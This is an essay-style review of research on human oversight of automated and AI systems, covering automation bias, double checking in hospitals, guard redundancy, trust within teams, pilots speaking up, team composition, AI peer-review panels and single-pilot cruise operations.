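The first inspector can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot was right for three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched for equally long and covered as much of each board, so a manager who monitored only time and coverage would not have noticed the difference. Those working after the robot seem to have looked without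 taking in what they saw, like the students in the previous section who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Although the second check was weaker than it looked, the robot and the person together did much better than the person alone. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects. Adding 3.3 of the remaining five brings the total to about 98 per cent, provided the person didn't delete correct marks. People working alone found about 80 per cent.

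The results are less favourable when the machine that goes first is no better than a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports on double reading in which the second reader's verdict was final. When radiologists read first, they detected 84.3 per cent of cancers, and the second reading raised this to 90.7 per cent. When AI read first, it detected 83.6 per cent, but a radiologist's second reading raised this to only 85.2 per cent. Double reading that began with AI also wrongly recalled more healthy women. The AI had raised more false alarms than the radiologists who read first, so second readers may have discounted its correct warnings too.

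Requiring independent checks does not guarantee that they happen. Nurses in many hospitals must check certain medicines in pairs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour shaped what the second nurse looked for, and these "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), a study that observed nurses on children's wards, describes how this happens. The nurses needed two signatures but were short of staff and time, and some thought an independent second check unnecessary for many familiar medicines. One said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday,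 it's still right today". The hospital's records would show two checks even though only one person had worked out the dose.

### Can more checkers make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra security forces could increase the risks they were hired to reduce. The design researcher Donald Norman sets out Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

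Sagan's first reason is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Norman's example is the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, and damage there cut them all. In a guard force, the common cause could be a guard who works for the attackers, and every new recruit makes it more likely that the force includes one. Sagan also expects shirking, his word for social loafing, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe a backup will protect them.

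Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that a smaller group might have caught the mistake, but this case cannot confirm that, because many reviewers can miss the same mistake either when each relies on the others or when the same drawing misleads them all.

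In Sagan's model of shirking, adding guards can sharply reduce the group's chance of stopping an attack. A single guard has a 75 per cent chance, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, points out that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the sharp drop disappears.

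| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn considers the multiplying version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and presumably find them of some use. He adds that numbers can help because guards who believe they can win are more likely to stand and fight, and because a larger force can follow a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a critical task alone. But a facility that expands its guard force quickly may cut training and background checks. Nobody had published data on the size of these effects, so Bunn proposed measuring them in mock attacks.

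Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system based on Sagan's hypotheses. Common-cause failure made the simulated system less secure as it grew. Shirking mainly wasted guards and made the common-cause problem worse. The simulation shows what its assumptions imply, but it doesn't establish whether real guards behave that way.

Experiments on inspection give some support to Sagan's point about shirking and less to his point about overcompensation. The first inspectors in Cymek's experiments knew someone would check after them but still searched at least as thoroughly as people working alone. Where people did loaf, individual feedback or a blind check preserved much of the benefit of a second person. All these experiments used teams of two, so they provide little evidence about a review with 100 people. Blind checks also can't protect against something that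 misleads each person separately.

### When every overseer uses the same AI

An AI system that several overseers consult can be a common cause of error. In the experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 18 of 42 students accepted their aid's wrong diagnosis, while only one of 14 without an aid went wrong. If these students worked in pairs that never communicated, both members would go wrong about 18 per cent of the time when their aids were wrong (0.43 squared), compared with about 0.5 per cent when neither had an aid. The pairs are hypothetical, but the calculation shows that two people can check separately and conscientiously and still share a cause of error.

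There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether two overseers catch more than one. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have removed disagreement that would have been useful to the editor. But the trial covered only one paper, and the original reviewers gave their ratings after the paper's authors had replied to criticism, while the four had not seen those replies. Similar ratings are also not necessarily wrong, and the final decision was the same both times.

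Giving each overseer a different AI system may not help much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, reports that three AI reviewers of the same paper tended to raise the same criticisms, so a second or third often added little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

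The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share particular flaws. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question because they all lacked information would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also several generations old. Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after ChatGPT's release, and found none. That test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and its subjects were unusually skilled forecasters with good reason to trust their own judgment.

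An AI's check on a person can also fail to be independent. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of doctors working with a language model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, but only 3 per cent of the time when it answered first. If a hospital shows the model the doctor's conclusion before asking for a second opinion, the model may therefore just repeat that conclusion.

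One way to avoid this is to have the person and the AI judge each case separately, and to call in a second person only if they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested this rule on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to break a tie in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

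The tie-breakers' decisions also show how far people and AI fail on the same cases. None of the tie-breakers had seen the AI's answer. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time if it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People who first reached the right answer and then saw wrong AI advice did better, keeping their answer 80 per cent of the time. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, and people often refused to change their minds when it was right. The rule would be less attractive where the AI's rare mistakes do serious harm. Berger and colleagues also combined decisions that people had already made, so nobody knew they were part of a team or had a reason to loaf.

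A breast-screening programme has used a similar arrangement with patients. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without seeing the software's result. A case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or if the software gave it the highest risk score. The radiologists saw the software's findings only at that meeting, so the software could not influence the first two readings but could still flag a cancer that both had missed. This arrangement cannot help with a cancer that all three miss, and Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult are often difficult for AI as well.

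## Does trust between team members help or weaken checking?

Blind checks keep a second opinion independent by hiding the first. Most overseers can't work that way all day, because they share a cockpit or a reading room with colleagues and depend on much of what those colleagues tell them. They have to decide when to check for themselves. Intrateam trust, the trust that team members have in one another, lets them divide the work but also gives them a reason not to check.

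### Trusting a colleague, trusting the machine, and feeling safe to speak

Suppose a resident opens a head scan that a senior radiologist has just read as normal. The software hasn't flagged it either, but she thinks she can see a thin subdural haemorrhage. She trusts the senior radiologist's competence so much that she doubts what she sees. She doesn't much trust the software, which she knows misses many subdural haemorrhages, so the lack of a flag doesn't reassure her. She is also afraid to question the radiologist, because last month he ridiculed a colleague who did.

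The resident lacks psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision, without anyone punishing or humiliating them. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson made the idea familiar with a 1999 study of 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for instance by discussing errors. The resident's fear and her faith in her colleague call for different remedies. Figures on how often he misses a subdural haemorrhage might correct her faith in him, but she would still be afraid to tell him he had missed one.

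These attitudes also come apart in experiments. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs with two drones of different reliability. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but a partner's opinion of a drone had no detectably greater influence on friends. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) measured what people thought of a technician who used AI support. When the technician made an error, people trusted the technician less, while their trust in the AI did not detectably change. (The analysis did not test whether the two effects differed from each other, so the AI may have lost a little trust as well.)

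### Trusting teams perform better, but do they check?

The largest body of evidence favours trust. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) pooled 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a corrected correlation of 0.30 between intrateam trust and performance. If both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average trust has about a 60 per cent chance of above-average performance. The correlation held after the analysis accounted for teams' past performance, so trust is less likely to be just a by-product of success.

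ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of the research for managers, reports that the link between trust and performance was weakest in teams whose members could do their tasks independently. The link also varied with how much members differed in authority and in skill. Morrissette (2020), in *Trust and performance in business teams*, objects that the analysis treated whole firms, districts and schools as equivalent to teams, so the average may not describe any particular kind of team well.

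A more basic difficulty for oversight is that performance includes much more than catching errors. The students in Skitka's study scored better overall with an automated aid, even though they missed more of the events it failed to announce. A trusting team could likewise get more done and still let more of its rare mistakes through.

Langfred (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members of teams with higher trust monitored one another less. Teams performed worse when they combined high trust with high individual autonomy, meaning that members decided for themselves how and when to do their part.

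People who trust a colleague to do good work probably stop inspecting it because they would gain little, and because inspection takes time and can look like an accusation. This may do little harm if the two work closely together, because they will run into the colleague's mistakes in their own work. But if each works alone, nobody comes across a mistake unless they look for it. The parts may also fail to fit together, and the team finds out only when it assembles them.

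Langfred's study is correlational, so it can't establish that trust caused any of this. Teams may have monitored less because their members needed less monitoring, and heavy monitoring may have reduced trust. The participants were students, and none supervised automation. Still, a software engineer who directs several AI agents alone has a great deal of autonomy. If colleagues trust that engineer and check the work less, they may have few other chances to notice a problem.

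Trust and monitoring can also rise together. De Jong and Elfring (2010), in *How does trust affect the performance of ongoing teams*, studied teams of tax consultants who worked together over a long period. Trust was associated with more monitoring and more effort, which accounted for part of its association with performance. The two studies' results may differ because monitoring meant different things in the two settings. A tax consultant who keeps track of a colleague's progress can step in to help, and someone who trusts the team may see this as help rather than suspicion. People who expect to work together for years may also have more to gain from catching each other's mistakes. Neither study manipulated trust, so they can't settle which explanation is right, but together they show that colleagues who trust one another don't necessarily stop checking one another.

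### Why someone who sees a problem stays silent

Monitoring prevents harm only if the person who notices a problem acts on it. On an airliner, the pilot who isn't flying must monitor the one who is and challenge any error. In a 1994 study, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had found the crew partly or wholly at fault. Of the 302 errors it identified, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error, and these occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers, who are second in command, made 54 of the 70.

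Crews let some kinds of error pass much more often than others:

| Type of error | Errors made | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as leaving out a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The true shares may be higher, because the NTSB counted a failure to challenge only when it had enough evidence of one. It also couldn't tell whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or noticed it and said nothing.

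The NTSB suggested why a first officer might hold back. If the captain has forgotten to turn on a piece of equipment, the first officer can point it out without starting an argument. Telling the captain to break off a landing is harder, because the first officer has to be confident that the captain's judgment is wrong, and the captain may take the remark as a challenge to his authority. Of the 28 tactical decisions that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to act, which leave the first officer no clear moment to object. The first officer can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will correct the mistake.

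Rank may have added to the difficulty, because when the captain flies, the junior pilot has to correct the senior one. Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, yet the captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of these accidents. This could be because captains often take over in bad weather, so the NTSB excluded every accident that involved conditions like that. The captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. That is a small sample, and the NTSB drew no conclusion from it.

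Accident records suggest that crews who know each other well are safer than strangers, which is the opposite of what one would expect if trust simply made pilots careless. In seven of the 16 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the crew was on its first flight together. At the four airlines that the NTSB used for comparison, between 2.8 and 10.5 per cent of flights had a newly formed crew, so one would expect only one or two such accidents even at the highest rate. In an earlier NASA simulator experiment, crews who had recently flown together also made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. These findings concern familiarity, which isn't the same as trust. Two pilots who have flown together know each other's habits, so one may more easily notice when the other is doing something unusual.

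### When people speak up and nobody listens

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined transcripts of what crews said before 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Crew members had raised a concern about some hazard in all but two of the accidents, whereas many accounts of accidents assume that somebody knew and kept quiet.

This is consistent with the NTSB's findings because Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a danger, including a co-pilot's remark about birds near the runway, whereas the NTSB looked at whether anyone had challenged a particular error. A crew can talk about the weather, the fuel and the engines without anyone telling the captain to turn back. Crews also raised some concerns too late, or about faults they could not fix.

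In other cases, junior crew members felt able to give a good warning, but their colleagues ignored it. Before Kalitta flight 808 stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about the low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light to guide the landing. On Surinam Airways flight 764, the first officer told the captain that the aircraft looked too high for the runway, and the captain answered, "Now it's okay." In 33 of the accidents, crews responded poorly to concerns more than once. Junior members spoke up less in crews that listened less well, but the association was weak, with listening accounting for under 5 per cent of the variation in speaking up.

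In further work from the same research group, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) analysed 45 flight-deck transcripts in *Safety listening in high-risk situations* and concluded that a crew that engages with a concern can build a shared and accurate understanding of the danger. Pandolfo analysed 412 incidents in her thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), and found that listening helped teams regain their grasp of the situation and that this made the incidents less severe.

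Since around 1980, airlines have tried to improve both speaking up and listening through crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, question decisions and divide up work. Noort and colleagues found that crews in later accidents listened better but spoke up less than those in earlier ones. Both changes appeared only among airlines from countries with low "power distance", where people are less willing to accept inequalities of power as legitimate. The listening result is tentative because the test statistic they report is too small for the significance level they give.

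The fall in speaking up could mean that the training failed or that it worked. If crews now raise concerns in time and land safely, they leave no accident transcript, and a larger share of the remaining accidents will involve crews who stayed silent. Accident transcripts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Counting the failures of trained crews has the same weakness. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, 1997) examined 169 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and judged that pilots' performance contributed to about 30 per cent. In at least a third of those, pilots did not correctly use CRM principles. These figures show that the problem persisted, but not how many accidents CRM prevented. There is better reason to think that a single course is not enough. According to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that the NTSB endorsed, attitudes improve after a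 first course but tend to slip back to their former level without further training. The NTSB therefore wanted airlines to have crews practise challenging each other in realistic simulated flights as well as discuss it in a classroom.

### Trust that matches reliability

The resident needs calibrated trust in the software, which may not mean more trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust led the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, while distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automatic controllers that could have helped them.

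Lee and See also separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An overseer with 50 cases waiting may rely on a tool she doesn't trust.

A person's trust in a system can match its average performance and still be wrong for particular tasks. A radiologist who relied on the Geneva tool's overall sensitivity would trust it too little for some types of bleeding and far too much for subdural haemorrhages. The remedy is to trust each part or function of a system according to how well it works, which Lee and See call functional specificity. They use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is low, a large fall in a machine's reliability produces only a small fall in trust.

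The same ideas apply to trust between people. A nurse may be right to trust a colleague's arithmetic for familiar doses but wrong to trust it for a drug neither of them has given before.

### Does trust in a machine spread through a team?

Few people have used a system enough to judge for themselves how far to trust it, so they also rely on what colleagues tell them. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had 15 pairs of people search for threats with the help of two drones, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated how far they trusted it, and told their partner the rating. After hearing their partner's rating, each person also rated the other drone.

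Guo and colleagues model a person's trust in a drone as α/(α + β), where α represents good experiences with the drone and β represents bad ones. A partner's report counts as indirect experience. If the partner trusts the drone more than the person does, α rises by the difference between their ratings, multiplied by the person's trust in the partner and by a weight for how strongly reports affect that person. If the partner trusts the drone less, β rises in the same way.

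For example, a team member with α = 6 and β = 4 has a trust of 0.60 in the drone. If reports have a weight of 5 and a partner whom they trust at 0.8 rates the drone 0.9, α increases by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, and their trust in the drone rises to 7.2/11.2, or 0.64. If they trusted the partner at only 0.2, it would rise to 0.61.

A model that included these indirect experiences matched people's ratings more closely than one that didn't. For the better drone, the average error fell from 0.075 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this improvement was expected because the fuller model has two more numbers to adjust for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to set those numbers. The experiment shows that people can be influenced in this way, but the participants heard their partner's rating just before giving their own, so the influence may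 be weaker in an ordinary workplace.

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies in which a teammate's trust in an AI system strongly predicted a person's own trust in it. This link disappeared when the person considered that teammate less trustworthy. The drone study with friends and strangers found no such difference, but people may consider a stranger a trustworthy judge of drones.

In a laboratory experiment by Duan and colleagues, 40 people worked on simulated reconnaissance flights in linked teams of two humans and an AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams, and between teams it spread largely by word of mouth. A hospital department could similarly give up on a useful tool after hearing about another department's brief problems with it.

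Team members can reasonably let each other's experience shape their trust in a tool. If one radiologist has seen the tool fail after a change of scanner settings, her colleagues should trust it less after she tells them. But a team may mistake repetition for evidence. If five people trust a tool because the same colleague recommended it, their trust rests on one person's experience, and a manager can learn little about the tool from their agreement.

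Talking does not always make team members' trust in automation more similar. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated the combined effect of conversations and each member's own experience, and found that members' trust did not settle at similar values over time. On the long missions they had in mind, such as deep-space exploration, one member might check everything while another checks nothing, without either realising it.

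### Trusting people and still checking their work

A team needs more than calibrated trust to decide when to check. Suppose a nurse prepares 99 doses in 100 correctly. Colleagues are right to trust her, but she will still make about ten mistakes in 1,000 doses, and a colleague who catches 70 per cent of them will stop seven. Whether stopping those seven is worth the time depends on what a wrong dose would do to the patient. If each nurse decides whom to check, the ward's best people will tend to be skipped, which is a mistake for the most dangerous drugs. If the ward instead chooses in advance which doses need a second calculation, and applies the rule to everyone, a request for a check doesn't reflect one colleague's opinion of another. The check also has to show what each person found, because people sharing a task work harder when they expect individual feedback.

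Agreed limits can make it easier to speak up. Many airlines set limits on an aircraft's speed and rate of descent at specified heights during the approach, and require the crew to abandon the landing if the aircraft is outside them. The first officer can then read out a number instead of disputing the captain's judgment. This does not always work. In two of the accidents that the NTSB studied, the captain continued the approach despite being outside the limits at more than one of these heights. The captain must still be willing to act on the limits, and a formal right to stop an operation is of little use to someone who is afraid to use it. Leaders therefore need training in how to respond to concerns, including mistaken ones, because juniors who expect a leader to listen are more likely to speak up, and to do so sooner.

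Members of a team overseeing a machine could each write down how far they trust it for a given kind of case, and what they have seen it do, before they compare their views. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs and shared displays of how the automation has performed, which would also give people more reliable information than rumour.

The simplest change at the resident's hospital might be a rule that two conflicting readings always go to another radiologist, who isn't told which came from the senior doctor. The resident would still have to record what she saw, but her disagreement would trigger a routine review, and she could continue to think highly of her colleague.

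## What mix of people does a complex system need?

Organisations that oversee complex systems have to decide how many people to assign and what each of them should know. On a team overseeing a tool that detects haemorrhages on scans, another radiologist can settle a disagreement about one scan. But if the tool starts marking calcium as blood at every site after a change of scanner settings, an engineer might be the better addition, even though an engineer can't diagnose a haemorrhage, because tracing the cause takes some knowledge of scanners and software.

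### When does a group do better than its best member?

A task is more complex the more parts it has and the more those parts depend on one another. Finding out why false alarms have doubled at three hospitals is more complex than reading a dial, because the scanners, the software and the mix of patients may all have changed, and each change may alter the effect of the others.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied complexity without changing the kind of task. Participants assigned imaginary students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and participants tried to maximize the total value without breaking rules, such as one that kept two particular students apart. An easy problem had six students, four rooms and two rules. A hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules, so moving one student to a better room could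 easily cause problems for several others.

The researchers first measured the skill of 1,200 people working alone. Later, 197 groups of three solved new problems together by text chat, while 237 people worked alone. The researchers compared the groups with sets of three people drawn from those who had worked alone, asking how well a manager would have done by giving the job to just one of the three. The manager might pick that person at random, or choose whoever had scored highest, worked fastest or been most efficient (score divided by time taken) in the first round.

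At every level of complexity, groups produced better solutions than a randomly chosen person but slightly worse solutions than the person with the highest earlier score. Groups were no faster on simple problems, but they finished the most complex ones as quickly as the fastest individuals. They were also less efficient than the selected individuals on simple problems and more efficient than any of them on the most complex.

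Working together added about the same amount of time to every problem. Groups kept trying alternatives after they had found their best solution, and they took longer to agree to submit one. They saved more time finding that solution as the problems became more complex, perhaps because they could divide up the work. But groups failed to submit their best solution about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the highest-scoring individuals.

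This measure of efficiency is based on elapsed time. Three people who finish a task as quickly as one use three times as much working time, which may be worthwhile in an emergency but wasteful during routine work.

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, used the same kind of problem with 85 people, mostly students, and found the opposite pattern. Working together improved scores on easy problems and lowered them on hard ones. Group members could talk to one another, which may have demanded more attention than text chat. But there were only seven groups at each level of difficulty, and the hard problems, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, may not have been complex enough for groups to benefit.

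Neither experiment involved monitoring. Assigning rooms keeps everyone busy, and three people can divide 18 students among themselves. An overseer may wait hours for something to notice, and a team can't divide up a single warning light. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, cites a 1940 study that concluded that groups did better on tasks requiring originality and insight but not on predictable, routine ones. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment in which people classified images, a task closer to what many overseers do.

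The room problems are a better guide to what happens after an alarm, when overseers have to diagnose a fault and choose a response, often quickly. An organisation might therefore have a few people keep watch and a larger group on call. The larger group would still lose time agreeing on an answer. Almaatouq and colleagues, whose groups had no leader, suggest that appointing one might help.

### Which differences between people matter?

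*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) uses the same experiment to compare how four characteristics of a group affected its score: members' average skill at the task, the spread of their skill, their ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes, and whether they approached the problem in different ways. Average skill had more than twice the effect of the spread of skill and three times the effect of reading emotions. Differences in approach had no detectable effect. But a model using all four characteristics explained only about 24 per cent of the variation in scores, so a manager who knew them would still often be wrong about which group would do best.

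Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, also emphasise members' ability. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Horwitz and Horwitz linked diversity in job-related characteristics, such as expertise, to better team performance, but found no such link for demographic diversity.

Lu Hong and Scott Page had made the bolder claim in 2004 that a diverse group can outperform a group of more able people. In their model, problem solvers take turns to improve a solution, each starting from where the last one got stuck. The best individuals tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. Someone with a different method can then make progress, even if that person would do worse alone. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions of their theorem already contain almost all of its conclusion. They guarantee that, for any solution short of the best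 one, somebody in the pool can improve it. They also allow the "most able" group to consist of copies of a single problem solver, so few real employers face the choice the theorem describes.

The room experiment can't settle the dispute. Almaatouq and colleagues sorted people into two styles by their answer to one survey question, and nobody in a group had information the others lacked. In oversight, people often know different things, and the value of a second person then depends on which errors the system makes.

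Suppose a radiologist catches 90 per cent of errors that are visible in the image but only 30 per cent of those that come from the scanner or the software. An engineer catches 20 per cent of the first kind and 80 per cent of the second. If either person's warning counts, and they miss errors of a given kind independently, they catch these shares overall:

| | Half of errors are visible in the image | Nine in ten are |
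|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 60% | 84% |
| One engineer | 50% | 26% |
| Two radiologists | 75% | 94% |
| One radiologist and one engineer | 89% | 91% |

If half the errors are visible in the image and half are not, the engineer is a better partner for a radiologist than a second radiologist would be, despite catching fewer errors alone. A second radiologist is better when nine in ten errors are visible. An organisation can't make this choice well without knowing how its system fails.

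People can also acquire the missing knowledge. The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) recommends that team members sometimes do the machine's job, which keeps them in practice and teaches them what the machine can't do. A pilot flying by hand may see signs of turbulence before the automation responds. The council also sees benefits in rotating people through one another's jobs, because they can then stand in for a colleague and communicate better. Rotation takes time away from each person's speciality, though, so a team that relies on deep expertise can use it only to a limited extent.

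In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 articles on safety-critical systems and concluded that overseers need specialised training as well as experience. They cite research on monitoring ships from shore, in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and handling several alarms at once, so new overseers may intervene too often even if they know how to intervene.

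### Overseeing is not the same job as doing the task

People who are good at a task don't automatically know how to oversee a machine that does it. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient, and several participants found it frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had sent her back to "old habits of grading exams".

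The participants understandably regraded everything. They knew how to grade, but nobody had told them where the AI tended to go wrong, so they had little basis for choosing what to check. One said that more information about the system would have made it easier to concentrate on overseeing it.

On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking unusual answers and those with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. One group wanted to look at students the AI had failed. Some participants proposed the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

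Someone who checks only full marks can find marks that are too high but none that are too low, and someone who checks only failed students has the opposite problem. A random sample would show roughly how often the AI is wrong, but would contain few errors if they are rare. An overseer who wants to know the error rate and also correct the worst errors needs both random and targeted checks, which ordinary graders seldom have to think about. The researchers didn't measure how many wrong marks people found, so the workshops can't show which approach works best.

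The participants then sketched the software they would have liked to use. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it would have drawn them back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. An organisation could go further and give the two jobs to different people. One person could look for patterns in the AI's mistakes, and experienced graders could re-mark the affected answers.

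### Panels of people and AI

AI systems can also fill some of the places on a review team. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested this with papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Scientists from the relevant fields judged each criticism in the human and AI reviews, and the researchers counted a criticism as good if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. They then simulated panels by recombining the reviews of 53 papers, each with three human and three AI reviewers.

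| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Criticisms that were not good | Good criticisms that nobody else on the panel raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Replacing one of the three humans with an AI did not change the number of good, distinct criticisms, and it gave authors fewer poor ones to read. Replacing a second human slightly lowered the number of good, distinct criticisms, though the drop could be due to chance. Replacing all three halved that number.

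The human and AI reviewers seem to have brought different knowledge. The AI reviewers opened the code that accompanied a paper, which one expert admitted they rarely had time to do. But one AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details of the analysis. A specialist would have known that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep those details internal.

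The last column of the table probably makes the all-AI panel look worse than it was. The count excludes any good criticism made by more than one reviewer, instead of including it once. The three AIs together made about 7.5 good criticisms per paper, but a serious flaw that all three noticed added nothing to their 1.8. The researchers also limited each AI to five criticisms, while the humans had no limit. When they raised the limit to 15 for a later model, GPT-5.4, it produced about seven criticisms per paper instead of four, and an AI judge still rated about 95 per cent of them good. The models in the simulated panels were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and newer systems may divide the work with people differently.

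Adding an AI to filter out poor criticisms also removed many good ones. For the panel of two humans and one AI, the filter cut poor criticisms from 11.5 to 4.7 per paper, but it also cut good, distinct ones from 3.9 to 2.2. An editor with little time might accept that loss, but someone checking a reactor's design probably shouldn't.

These panels were hypothetical. The reviewers worked separately and without the time pressure of a control room, so the numbers measure how much different reviewers cover, but not how well they would work together.

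### How many pilots does an airliner need in cruise?

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can take turns resting. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, a crew of two would take turns instead, with one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. A more ambitious proposal would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

The case for the first proposal is that automation already does most of the flying in cruise. Two people watching an autopilot can both lose concentration, and accident records contain many errors that the second pilot did not challenge. If one pilot slept during cruise, that pilot might be more alert for the landing, and the airline could fly longer routes without extra crew.

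However, the cruise can become complex within minutes. If an engine fails while a storm is closing the nearest airport, the pilots have to solve a problem with many connected parts while still flying the plane. A crew large enough for an average hour may be too small for such an emergency. Accident records also leave out the errors that a second pilot caught in time.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both proposals from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. EASA scheduled experiments for early 2024 on single-pilot cruise, in normal flight and with system failures, and the researchers measured workload, situation awareness and decision-making. The project's risk assessment, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), appeared in June. EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs and within the limits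 of the research, safety equal to that of two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

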